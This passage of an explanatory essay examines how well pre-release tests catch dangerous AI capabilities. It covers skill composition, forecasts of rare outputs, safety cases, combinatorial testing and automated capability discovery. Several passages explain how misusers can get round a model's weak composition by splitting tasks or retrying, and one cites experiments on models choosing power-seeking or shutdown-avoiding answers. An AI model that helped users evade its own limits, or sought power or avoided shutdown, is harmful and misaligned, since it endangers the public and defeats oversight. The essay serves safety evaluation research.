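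Testers can partly make up for small numbers of tests by estimating the chance of events they have not seen. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, measured how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, even when it had not yet done so. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

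The forecasts held across impressive increases of up to a thousandfold, which is the difference between a million test runs and a single day of a billion uses. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones, and the misuse experiments assumed that adversaries do not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success, with risk estimates from 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries predicting the worst cases in the rest. However, all the queries were paraphrases of 309 originals, so the result is little evidence about new kinds of request. Both methods also require someone to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance.

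### Planning for discovery

People who hold this view conclude that when a test finds no dangerous abilities, developers should treat the result as provisional. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a released model's capabilities appears. They also want safeguards that could work against capabilities nobody has identified. Schuett proposes an audit team that reports directly to the company's board. The team would question how the developer chose what to test, and would try to predict later test results from earlier ones to judge how far to trust the results.

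Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The paper also describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend heavily on how people use them.

People who hold this view can still disagree about whether a developer should release a model in order to learn about it. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people discover some of a model's abilities only after a million users have tried it. They agree that releasing models to some users at a time has been an important way to learn their limits. This is a good argument for gradual release when the surprises are likely to be mild, but a poor one when a single surprise could be a disaster or when the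 developer publishes the weights and cannot take them back.

### Whether any evidence could count against it

A critic might object that no test could refute this view, because whenever a test finds nothing dangerous, people who hold the view can say that the danger is still hidden. The objection is partly right, since doubts about a test are not evidence that a model has a hidden ability. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, weaknesses in testing can also make a model look more capable in practice than it is.

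The best reply is that the view implies a prediction about many releases, though not about any particular model. Researchers could fix a level of danger and a period, such as a year after release, and count the models found within that period to have a hazardous capability that pre-release tests had missed or underestimated. If this happened to half of all major releases, the chance of five in a row without a case would be only 3 per cent. If the predicted rate were one in ten, it would take 29 releases in a row without a case to cast similar doubt on the view. At one in a hundred it would take about 300, so the most cautious version of the view is almost impossible to refute in practice, although even that rate could be too high if the harm were severe enough.

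The count would have to exclude broken safeguards, because otherwise a single competition like the one with 60,000 attacks would dominate it. It should also exclude capabilities that add little to what people could already do without the model, which Anderljung and colleagues would not call dangerous. Secret discoveries are harder to deal with, because someone who finds a hazardous capability and means to use it will probably not report it. The true rate could therefore be higher than the count, but if holders of the view explained every low count this way, the view would again be untestable.

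## The view that weak composition makes dangerous combinations rare

The number of skill combinations is worrying only if models can perform a good share of them. People who expect dangerous combinations to be rare argue that models are too poor at combining skills to do so. If they are right, a model can perform far fewer than C(N,k) combinations, and a developer might even be able to test all the ones it can perform.

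### How far weak composition could shrink the space

Suppose a model has 1,000 skills, only one pair in ten works together, and a larger set works only if every pair in it does. A set of k skills contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If pairs work or fail independently of one another, the expected number of working sets is

C(1000,k) × 0.1^(k(k − 1)/2)

| k | All skill combinations | Pairs in each set | Sets expected to work |
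|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 1 | 49,950 |
| 3 | 166 million | 3 | 166,000 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 6 | 41,000 |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 10 | 825 |
| 6 | 1.4 quadrillion | 15 | 1 |

Testers could find all of these in about eight days at one test a second, by trying every pair and then only the larger sets whose pairs had all worked. This is the best case for the view, and it assumes independence. If 100 of the skills all worked with one another and no other skills combined, only 1 per cent of pairs would work, but there would be 3.9 million working sets of four and 75 million sets of five. Skills from one trade, such as programming, may well cluster like this.

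The argument also depends on failures that rule a combination out, because occasional errors shrink the effective space very little. If a model could combine every set of four skills two times in three, all 41 billion sets would still be in that space.

One reason to expect models to fail outright at many skill combinations is that those combinations are rare in training. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that individual skills are abundant in training text, but a few complex combinations are common and most hardly ever appear. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly that models' abilities are uneven and carry over poorly to tasks unlike their training data. In one of her examples, models did worse on simple sums about picking kiwis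 when the question mentioned that a few of the kiwis were small.

Mitchell does not conclude that dangerous abilities are rare, and uneven performance alone would not make them rare. If success at one task is a poor guide to how a model will do at similar tasks, failure is a poor guide too, so testers who see a model fail at one dangerous task cannot assume that it will fail at the next.

### Facts that models know but fail to join

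The best-known evidence of weak composition is the compositionality gap, which Ofir Press and colleagues described in 2022. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often failed even when they could answer each step separately. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer both steps correctly.

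Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested for the gap in newer models. Their 18 tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author and translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish. Each prompt showed ten examples and then a new question. On a sample of four tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39 per cent for the largest, with 405 billion, but it did not fall between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that reasons before it answers.

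Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that, for one small Llama model, the share of questions whose steps the model knew did not predict how often it answered the full questions correctly. This makes it harder to tell from tests of a combination's parts whether the combination is dangerous or safe.

Small models still show the gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three open models with one to two billion parameters recalled at least 19 of 20 facts at each step, but correctly combined only 11 to 14 of the 20 pairs, depending on the model and the wording. They typically stopped after the first step, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

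Even the successes may overstate how well models compose. One test question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because the name and the country often appear in the same text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by training models on invented facts. GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did well at combining two invented facts when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, both failed, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

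Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at composition. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All three correctly answered at least 93 per cent of one-step questions but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions. The paper attributes the failure to the data used in the models' first round of training, not to their size. But the largest had only 774 million parameters, so Khandelwal and Pavlick's results are a better guide to large models.

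Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation of how a model can know a fact but be unable to use it. They trained a small network from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 made-up entities, and on 273,600 two-step chains that used only 95 per cent of those facts. The network learned the other 2,000 facts only individually, not as part of a chain.

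The network eventually joined new pairs perfectly when both facts came from the 95 per cent. With more training, it also improved on pairs whose first fact was one of the 2,000. But when the second fact was one of the 2,000, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on. This seems to be because of how the network divides work between its layers. For a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the middle entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. Training had never required the upper layers to do this with the 2,000 facts.

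If large models work the same way, a model might be able to recite a rare and dangerous fact but not use it as the second step of a plan, which would be real protection. However, the experiment used a tiny network that answered without writing out intermediate steps, and running the same layers twice largely fixed the failure.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

Joining two facts is a narrow form of composition. *When Skills Fail to Compose* tests combinations of procedures and finds much worse failures. Its experiments trained each skill as a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned input vectors placed before the text while the model stays fixed. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. A second group of skills edited names and totals in records.

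With both blocks in one prompt, the models averaged between 0.9 and 7.6 per cent. When software applied the first skill in one call and passed the result to a second call, they averaged between 88.2 and 100 per cent. In all 27 ordered pairs of digit skills, the two skills interfered with each other on every model tested.

Some combinations did work, with median accuracy of 100 per cent when the researchers paired a new digit skill with an operation that had appeared in its training. In another experiment, they trained skills alongside particular partners, then replaced each partner with a separately trained version of the same operation. Median accuracy fell from 98.0 to 12.7 per cent on one model and from 95.3 to 0.5 per cent on another, although every replacement worked at least 90 per cent of the time on its own. The skills had apparently adapted to their particular partners rather than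 becoming able to combine more generally.

This supports the idea that whole classes of combination can fail, but it is weak evidence about the skills of a large commercial model. The study used synthetic tasks and open models with at most seven billion parameters. The researchers told the models which skills to use and in what order, did not let them reason step by step, and tested no chains longer than two skills. Soft prompts are also fragile in ways that ordinary skills may not be. An empty gap of 20 positions between the block and the text disabled 63 of the 66 skills tested this way.

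### How errors build up over a long task

A model that can combine two steps may still fail when a task needs twenty. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied 3-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

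Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. The problems it got right tended to be ones whose partial calculations had appeared more often in training. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were largely matching patterns they had seen, which would leave them unable to handle combinations that nobody had written down.

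The standard formula for how errors build up is simple. If a task has k steps, each succeeds with probability p and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

p^k

At p = 0.9 and k = 10, this is about 35 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula, following an earlier argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and turn it round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a level s:

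k = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success at each step (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | Steps before success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | about 693 |

How reassuring the formula is therefore depends on the value of p. Reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. A slightly more accurate successor could therefore routinely perform a skill combination that the earlier model seems unable to perform.

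Sinha and colleagues also tested models over many steps by giving each one a list of words paired with numbers and asking it to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Among models that answered without reasoning, even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Their error rate rose as the task went on, partly because seeing their own mistakes made them more likely to make others. For such models, p^k overestimates the chance of completing k steps. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If p were constant, that would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Looking up numbers is much easier than most steps in a real task, but the result rules out a general claim that models cannot carry out long chains.

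### What checking and retrying change

The formula p^k assumes that nobody notices an error until the end. If someone can check each step and allow up to m independent attempts at it, the chance of completing the task becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^k

Allowing up to five checked attempts at each step raises the success rate per step from 90 per cent to 99.999 per cent, and the success rate over ten steps from 35 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Most steps work the first time, so the whole task takes only about 11 attempts on average, compared with a minimum of 10.

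How much retrying helps depends on how well the check catches wrong results. If it accepts every correct result but also half the wrong ones, the ten-step task succeeds only 58 per cent of the time. If it accepts only one wrong result in ten, the figure is 90 per cent. Retrying does not help with steps that the model cannot do at all. If p is 0.9 because one step in ten is beyond the model, every retry of such a step will fail, and the chance of completing ten steps stays at 35 per cent.

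Dziri and colleagues' mathematics also allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the chance of getting back on track after one. If s is the chance that the work is correct so far, the chance after the next step is

(1 − ε) × s + c × (1 − s)

Over a long task, the chance of success settles at c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 10 per cent, it falls towards zero if recovery is impossible, but levels off at 50 per cent if c is 0.1 and at 90 per cent if c is 0.9. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was tiny, because a model that had gone wrong would only reach the right answer by luck. That assumption was reasonable for a model writing out a multiplication in one go, but it is a poor one for an agent that can run a program, see that it fails and try again. Dziri and colleagues also recommended methods that let models improve their answers repeatedly.

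### Whether weak models are safe models

Most of these experiments measure average performance, but a person who wants to cause harm may need only one success. If a skill combination works once in 100 attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance that it works at least once. The person must also recognise the success. Someone using a model to find a house from a photograph can compare each suggested address with the picture, so wrong answers only waste time. But someone who asks for a long plan that will take months to show results cannot pick out the one good answer this way.

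Failures may also have consequences. Let S be the chance that one full attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt puts an end to the project, perhaps because it uses up scarce materials or alerts the police. A person who keeps trying until they succeed or have to stop will succeed with probability

S / (S + (1 − S) × d)

If S is 1 per cent and half of all failures end the project, the chance of eventual success is about 2 per cent. If only one failure in 100 ends it, the chance is about 50 per cent. Weak composition therefore protects well against harms that need an unbroken chain of steps with no feedback and no second chance, but gives little protection against harms that people can rehearse easily and in private. The level of protection can vary even within one type of crime. A fraudster who wants to deceive one particular person may have a single chance, while one who will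 settle for any victim can try thousands.

People can also combine the steps that a model fails to combine, so the best-documented failures are among the easiest to get around. A user who wants the capital of Hamlet's country can ask for the country, then ask for its capital, and the small models that failed at the combined question would nearly always get both right. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, a program that only passed a number from one call to the next raised the success rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

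To join a model's skills together, though, a person has to know how the task divides into steps. This is the most convincing reason to think that weak composition limits misuse, since an expert who can divide up a dangerous task may need the model less, and a novice may not know what to ask. But planning is also a skill, and the argument is weaker if the model has it. A model that plans well and carries out steps well, but does badly at the whole task in one answer, needs only a harness that takes it through the plan.

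Weak composition can even make it more likely that a dangerous capability is found only after release. A tester who gives the model a whole task in one prompt may record that the model cannot do it, and a user may later succeed by splitting the task in two.

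## The view that targeted tests can catch the dangers that matter

People who hold this view accept that nobody can test 41 billion skill combinations, but they think it's unnecessary because few outcomes are bad enough to justify holding back a model. Testers can start from those outcomes, work out what a model would have to do to bring each one about, and test for that. In the photograph example, they would give the model pictures of houses and ask for the addresses, without first listing its skills. A success would count whether the model had used hedges, road markings or something nobody had thought of.

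The amount of testing then depends on the number of harms, not the number of skills. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, a method for testing language models, make naming the tasks of interest the first step. Once testers have named a task, they can estimate how often a model succeeds at it, to within ε and with confidence 1 − α, from a random sample of

ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

examples. For an estimate within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 examples, whether the model has a hundred skills or a million. (Cybenko and colleagues quote 738 for a ten-point margin, which needs only 185.) The estimate holds only for examples like the ones in the sample, so a tester who uses pictures of suburban houses learns little about farmhouses.

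### How an inability argument works

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

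An inability argument is the simplest kind. It claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it had no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through one for cyberattacks:

1. State the objective, which is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. List the threat models, which Goemans and colleagues call risk models. One example is a technically trained person with no security expertise who uses the model against critical infrastructure.
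3. Choose proxy tasks for each risk model. These are exercises that testers can run safely and that predict real-world ability. Set a threshold at the score of a more skilled attacker.
4. Run the tests, and show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance.

The second step reduces testing the most. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They think a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere, so developers can judge a whole field from a few failures. But tasks that are easy for people may not be easy for models. If models' abilities are as uneven as Melanie Mitchell argues, a model could fail to help with a simple attack and still help with a harder one.

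The effort required in the fourth step depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough for an amateur attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, testers should keep improving their prompts, harness and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even then, a state might have private training data that lets it get more out of the model.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety margin that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, and for some further training. Once real gains exceed this allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Suppose testers would consider a model dangerous if it could locate 60 per cent of houses. If they expect a year of better scaffolds to add 20 percentage points, they should treat 40 per cent as the limit. This protects people only if the forecast is about right and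 the testers chose the right task.

In the same example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher. A few hundred test tasks could not establish a figure that small. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold instead, because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably.

### Whole tasks and their parts

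Testers can give a model the whole harmful task or each part separately. Goemans and colleagues use separate sets of exercises for finding security weaknesses and for exploiting them. They warn that adding up the scores may not show everything the model can do in the real world, because abilities interact.

A test of the whole task avoids this problem because it requires the full combination of skills, including any the testers forgot to list. But a realistic test may be too dangerous to run, and the volunteers in safer uplift studies may be less determined than real attackers.

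Tests of parts can still provide strong evidence that a model is unable to do the whole task. If every part is necessary, then

chance of the whole ≤ chance of the least likely part

A model that identifies the right region in only 2 per cent of photographs cannot find the right house in more than 2 per cent, however well it reads maps. A score near zero on one necessary skill can therefore show that a model lacks the combined ability, although high scores on every skill would not show that it has it. The exception is when the user can supply what the model lacks, as when a stalker already knows which town the person moved to and doesn't need the model to identify the region.

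### How software engineers cover combinations

Software engineers also have more combinations of settings than they can test. Many use combinatorial testing, which is explained in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), written for the US standards institute, NIST. The method relies on the finding that most software failures involve few factors. For example, a router might have a two-factor failure that occurs only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate.

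In one NASA application, a single factor alone triggered 67 per cent of failures. Combinations of up to two factors accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three for 98 per cent. In the other applications NIST studied, the total reached 100 per cent at four to six factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, nobody has since found a failure that needed more than six. Engineers who test every combination of up to six factors can therefore expect to catch nearly all failures, although NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that this is not guaranteed.

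They can do this with surprisingly few tests by using a covering array, a set of tests in which each test checks many combinations at once. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a word processor with ten options, such as bold and italic, that can each be on or off. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to set them. To cover every three-way setting, engineers need to check:

- 120 ways to choose three options out of ten
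- 8 ways to set each three, from all off to all on
- 120 × 8 = 960 three-way settings in total

Each test sets all ten options, so it checks one setting for each of the 120 groups of three options. Covering all 960 settings therefore takes at least 960/120 = 8 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues show an array that does it in 13.

The saving is even larger for bigger systems. For n options with v possible values each, the number of tests needed to cover every t-way setting grows in proportion to

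v^t × log n

Going from ten on/off options to 1,000 would therefore only about triple the number of tests.

Developers could use the same array for an agent with ten tools that users can switch on or off. They would run their safety tests on 13 configurations instead of 1,024 and still cover every combination of on and off settings for any three tools. This is a useful precaution, but it would miss dangers that need four tools, as well as any that the safety tests do not detect.

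### Why skills are harder to cover than settings

A single test of a word processor can set every option, but no sensible task uses all 1,000 of a model's skills. A task that uses 20 skills covers C(20,4) = 4,845 sets of four skills, so covering all 41 billion sets would take at least 8.5 million such tasks.

| Skills in each task | Sets of four in each task | Fewest tasks that could cover every set of four |
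|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 41 billion |
| 10 | 210 | 197 million |
| 20 | 4,845 | 8.5 million |
| 50 | 230,300 | 180,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that no two tasks contain the same set of four skills. A large developer could afford 8.5 million tests at a dollar each, but somebody would have to write that many sensible tasks, each needing 20 particular skills. If only 30 skills matter for a particular harm, they form 27,405 sets of four, and as few as 131 tasks with ten skills each might cover them. But the testers would first have to know which 30 skills matter.

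A model may also solve a task without using the skills that the task was meant to test. For example, testers might ask where a photograph was taken to see whether the model can work out the location from the plants, but the model might read it from a street sign. The testers would then record a skill combination as covered when the model had never used it.

A bigger problem is that a reassuring result rules out less in a capability test than in a software test. When a word processor passes a test, engineers can clear all 120 three-way combinations of settings in it. A test for a hazardous capability is reassuring when the model fails, but failing a task that needs 20 skills doesn't clear any of the 4,845 four-skill combinations within it. The model may have failed because it lacked just one skill, and it might manage many of the smaller combinations on their own.

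If the model succeeds, someone still has to notice that what it did is dangerous. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in software, the "test oracle problem", in which a thousand tests are of little use to engineers who don't know the correct results. Engineers can at least watch for crashes, but a model that combines four skills dangerously doesn't crash, and may simply give a good answer to an odd question. Testers who covered every combination would therefore still need to imagine the dangers.

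It is also unclear whether hazardous capabilities usually involve few skills, since NIST counted faults in software. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that, for systems that learn from data, how well the method works depends on how testers define the inputs and their possible values. To do this for a language model, testers would need a list of its skills, which nobody has.

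Early results with such systems are mixed. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) used two-, three- and four-way coverage to test a program that recognises objects in pictures, and concluded that the results would never reproduce the developer's own measures of quality. This limitation matters more for estimating an error rate than for finding a single hazard. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier uses of the method in deep learning aimed for variety and coverage and did not predict how combined factors change a system's behaviour. Such predictions would be more useful here because testers could use them to decide which combinations to skip.

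### Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample

Supporters of targeted testing can also use the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the pattern among the riskiest queries in a sample. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

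−log Q(n) = A × n^(−b)

where A and b are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Suppose one query in 10 works at least 0.01 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 works at least 1 per cent of the time. In powers of ten, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 2, so it halves whenever n grows a hundredfold. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| One query in | −log Q | Works at least this often |
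|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found none that worked much more than 1 per cent of the time should therefore expect at least one among 10 million queries to work about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Across different sample sizes, their forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. In another experiment, they forecast how likely a model was to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying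 itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. It works only if the riskiest queries in the sample follow the same pattern as much rarer ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small for this to hold. Suppose one user in a million thinks of a way to divide up a task that makes the model succeed nine times in ten. A sample of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not include this idea, and it could not be predicted from the ten riskiest queries. The method is therefore good at forecasting the effect of more attempts of a familiar kind but poor at forecasting a new skill combination. The misuse experiments also mostly measured how often a model's refusals failed, so they are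 better evidence about safeguards than about undiscovered capabilities.

### Searching for surprises

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have a model do some of the imagining. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", as follows:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of earlier tasks.
2. It writes a new type of task, with a way to score the answers.
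3. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks on subjects from puzzles to legal texts, at about ten cents per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' scores, though less so on very difficult tasks. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three simple sums wrong. This is a reason for caution about inability arguments, which assume that a model that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones.

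Automated discovery can find abilities that no tester thought to ask about, but only if the scientist model proposes tasks that reveal them. A run of 1,330 tasks also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible skill combinations. Starting the scientist model with tasks related to a known danger would probably be more useful, so that it generates variations the testers missed. Experts would still need to check the hardest tasks, where the automatic scores are least reliable and hazardous capabilities may be most likely.

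*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a few long, realistic tasks and studying each attempt closely. Most benchmarks measure average performance, which requires many attempts. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and some human help, because abilities that appear only under good conditions today may soon be common. People can therefore step in when an obstacle is unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human.

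In their first trial, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, which was losing track of login details the researchers had given it. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Building and submitting the app cost $25. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because other people could use agents to flood the store with apps.

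A success like this counts even if the average score on a benchmark would be close to zero. As with other tests, a failure proves much less, so open-world evaluations are more useful for detecting a danger than for supporting an inability argument. They are also hard to repeat and can be expensive. An Anthropic experiment in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues add that independent evaluations often find things that a company's own red team misses when it concentrates on known threats, which is a reason not to rely on targeted tests alone.

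### Harms that nobody has imagined

The main objection to targeted testing is that it catches only harms that someone has imagined. Goemans and colleagues largely concede this. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel, and say that developers may be unable to foresee the novel ones. For these, their inability argument becomes a plan for handling dangers discovered after release: monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could come too quickly for this to work, that nobody can recall published weights, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

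Supporters of targeted testing can reply that catastrophic harms share a few bottlenecks. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people has to obtain the means, make them work on a large scale and escape detection long enough to use them, however unusual the plan. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and each depends on at least one of five difficult abilities. If a model lacks all five, and its users cannot get them elsewhere, none of the plans will work. Testers could therefore rule out plans they had never imagined by testing only five abilities.

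This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on a complete list of bottlenecks. People know about bottlenecks mainly from what has stopped attackers in the past, and a model might help attackers get around them. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether a safety analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". The argument is more convincing for harms that require scarce materials and physical work than for harms that people can attempt entirely on a computer, where they can easily retry and may have many more routes.

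The model also has to fail at the bottlenecks. Testing showed that Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so targeted tests can catch a danger defined in advance. OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument for Astra's cyber risks. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of more dangerous models to argue instead that their safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

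### Where the three views disagree

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes down to five questions:

1. **Do training and better harnesses make models combine skills more reliably?** If so, weak composition offers only temporary protection.
2. **How often have people found hazardous capabilities only after release?** Those who expect late discoveries to continue should be able to point to real cases that are not just broken safeguards.
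3. **How much ability do pre-release tests leave unmeasured?** Inability arguments need the elicitation gap to be smaller than the safety margin, so it matters whether margins have been wide enough.
4. **How often are combinations of harmless parts dangerous?** The number of skill combinations is alarming only if a meaningful share of those that models can perform are hazardous.
5. **Can people still contain a danger that they find after release?** If they usually can, developers can afford to miss more before release.

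## Whether training and harnesses make models combine skills better

If a model combines skills poorly, that protects people only until someone fixes the problem. Developers, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model, can try training it on combinations of skills. Users can instead try building a harness that combines the skills, without changing the model.

### Training on combinations

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned two small open models for *Skill-Mix*, the test in which a model writes a short text that shows k skills at once. They divided its 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 held-out skills, such as logic and common sense. GPT-4 wrote training texts that each showed one, two or three skills, and they kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The held-out skills appeared only alone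 in these texts. After fine-tuning, they asked the models to combine the held-out skills. The table gives the share of combinations that earned full marks.

| Model | Training | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| | Single skills only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| | Up to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
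| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | None | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | Single skills only | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| | Up to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

In the control rows, for single skills, Llama 2 became much better at showing one skill at a time (from 46 to 87 per cent) but hardly any better at showing three, so it had lacked practice at combining skills. Both models also improved at sets of four, which were not in the training texts. GPT-4 might have favoured models trained on its own writing, so Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the grading with an Anthropic model, which gave higher marks overall but showed the same pattern. They lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, and they tested only language skills. The improvement required only about 14,000 short texts and four processors.

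Later studies mostly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a right answer. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 25 functions that each alter a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did. The model then practised nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and earned a reward only if the final string was right. The tests used functions that had not appeared in these pairs.

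Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions alone raised the model's accuracy from 5 to about 30 per cent on three nested functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on four. The gain depended on both the pairs and the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced about 90 per cent accuracy on those but almost none on three nested functions, and fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs never got above 2.6 per cent on three. The trained model was still unreliable. It solved 64 per cent of pairs, and each further function roughly halved its accuracy, which would leave about 0.2 per cent on chains of ten.

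Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice on strings helped with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining skills only on strings, solved 35 per cent of the three-step puzzles. If this kind of transfer is common, a developer who trains a model on harmless combinations may also make it better at hazardous ones that nobody has tested.

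### When training fails

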